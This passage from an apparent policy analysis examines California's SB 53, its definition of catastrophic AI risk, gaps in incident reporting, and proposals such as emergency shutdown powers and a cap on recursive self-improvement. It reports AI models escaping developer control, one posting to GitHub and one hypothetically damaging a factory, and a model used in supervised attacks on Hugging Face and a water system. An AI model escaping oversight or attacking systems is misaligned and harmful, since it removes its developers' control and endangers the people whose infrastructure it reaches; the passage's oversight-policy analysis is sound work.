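In the same month, the Carnegie Endowment published *Trust but Verify*, a study by Ziosi and colleagues (2026) of how to implement SB 53 and similar laws. They found that dangers that had been hypothetical a year earlier were now serious and documented, and they expected such incidents to become more frequent and more damaging. They support the basic approach, in which companies design their own risk management and governments check their claims. They call the act "a critical first step", but conclude that California needs to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

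That conclusion bears directly on the definition. The study describes SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later policy. But in the act's first year, legislators learned the most about the danger from an incident that, on the state's own reading, the act did not require anyone to report. They learned about the incident from the victim, the company, and investigators whose access the company controlled.

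### A yearly review of who, not what

Newsom's office defended SB 53 to Mission Local by saying that the state designed it to be updated as threats evolve. However, the act's updating procedure covers only which companies and models the act regulates.

The Department of Technology's yearly recommendations cover only the three definitions that set this scope. The department must consider federal and international thresholds, advice from industry, academics and the open-source community, and whether a company can tell before it starts training a model that the act will apply. It must also aim for simple definitions that outsiders can verify. These considerations are sensible for a computing or revenue threshold, but they would be of little help in deciding whether a supervised cyberattack should count as a catastrophe.

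The review could lead the legislature to extend the act to cheap distilled models, but that would not have made the Hugging Face attack reportable. OpenAI was already a large frontier developer, and the act already applied to its models. The attack did not trigger the reporting duty because it did not cause the kind of harm the duty requires.

The department can comment on the definition of catastrophic risk, but the act doesn't require it to. The emergency office's annual report will describe only critical safety incidents, so legislators who rely on it will learn least about the events that the definition leaves out.

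### What California proposed in November

California didn't wait for the first yearly review. The order that Newsom signed in September produced a set of recommendations on 18 November. The state's Government Operations Agency wrote them after consulting the emergency office and four outside experts, including Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Rob Reich of Stanford. According to the Governor of California's release, they propose that:

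- the state should set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment;
- companies should report more kinds of safety incident and develop verified ways to contain and shut down their models;
- the state should be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency;
- the state should be able to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

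The release neither proposes a new definition of catastrophic risk nor mentions the exclusions. Most of its proposals would bypass the definition. A cap on recursive self-improvement, for instance, would regulate an activity that isn't on the statutory list, since a model that designs its successor with the company's permission isn't evading anyone's control. Baseline standards could also cover manipulation or supervised hacking, but the release does not specify which dangers they would address.

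Wider incident reporting would help most quickly, and the legislature could achieve much of it by deleting a few words from the acts. If developers had to report a loss of control or a theft of weights even when it caused no death or injury, they would have to report nearly all the escapes described above. They still might not have to report the gang's supervised attack on a water system, because in that case nobody steals the weights or loses control of the model.

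OpenAI proposed a different test on 21 August, when it asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was the first major AI company to do so. OpenAI wants developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise confidential information. This would cover the attack on Hugging Face, however little damage it did. It might not cover the model that escaped and only posted to GitHub, and it would not cover an escape in which a model damaged a factory without taking any information.

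Arnold and Llerena would go further and base reporting on what officials most need to know. Developers would report events that are unexpected, that reveal advanced biological or cyber abilities, or that expose a failure of safety or security. This is the best of the three approaches for learning about new dangers, and it could include supervised attacks. But it is the least precise, so they want an agency that can write detailed rules. They would accept slower and less detailed reports in return for wider coverage.

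Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). On 7 December, state senators introduced bills for safety standards, stronger human oversight, emergency shutdown plans and a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI (KTVU, *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills*, 2026).

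California's legislature will have to define an emergency before the state can order a shutdown. The obvious choice is to reuse the existing definition of catastrophic risk, but that would include its oversight condition and exclusions. If criminals were supervising a model's attack on the state's hospitals, the company running the model could then argue that California had no power to order a shutdown.
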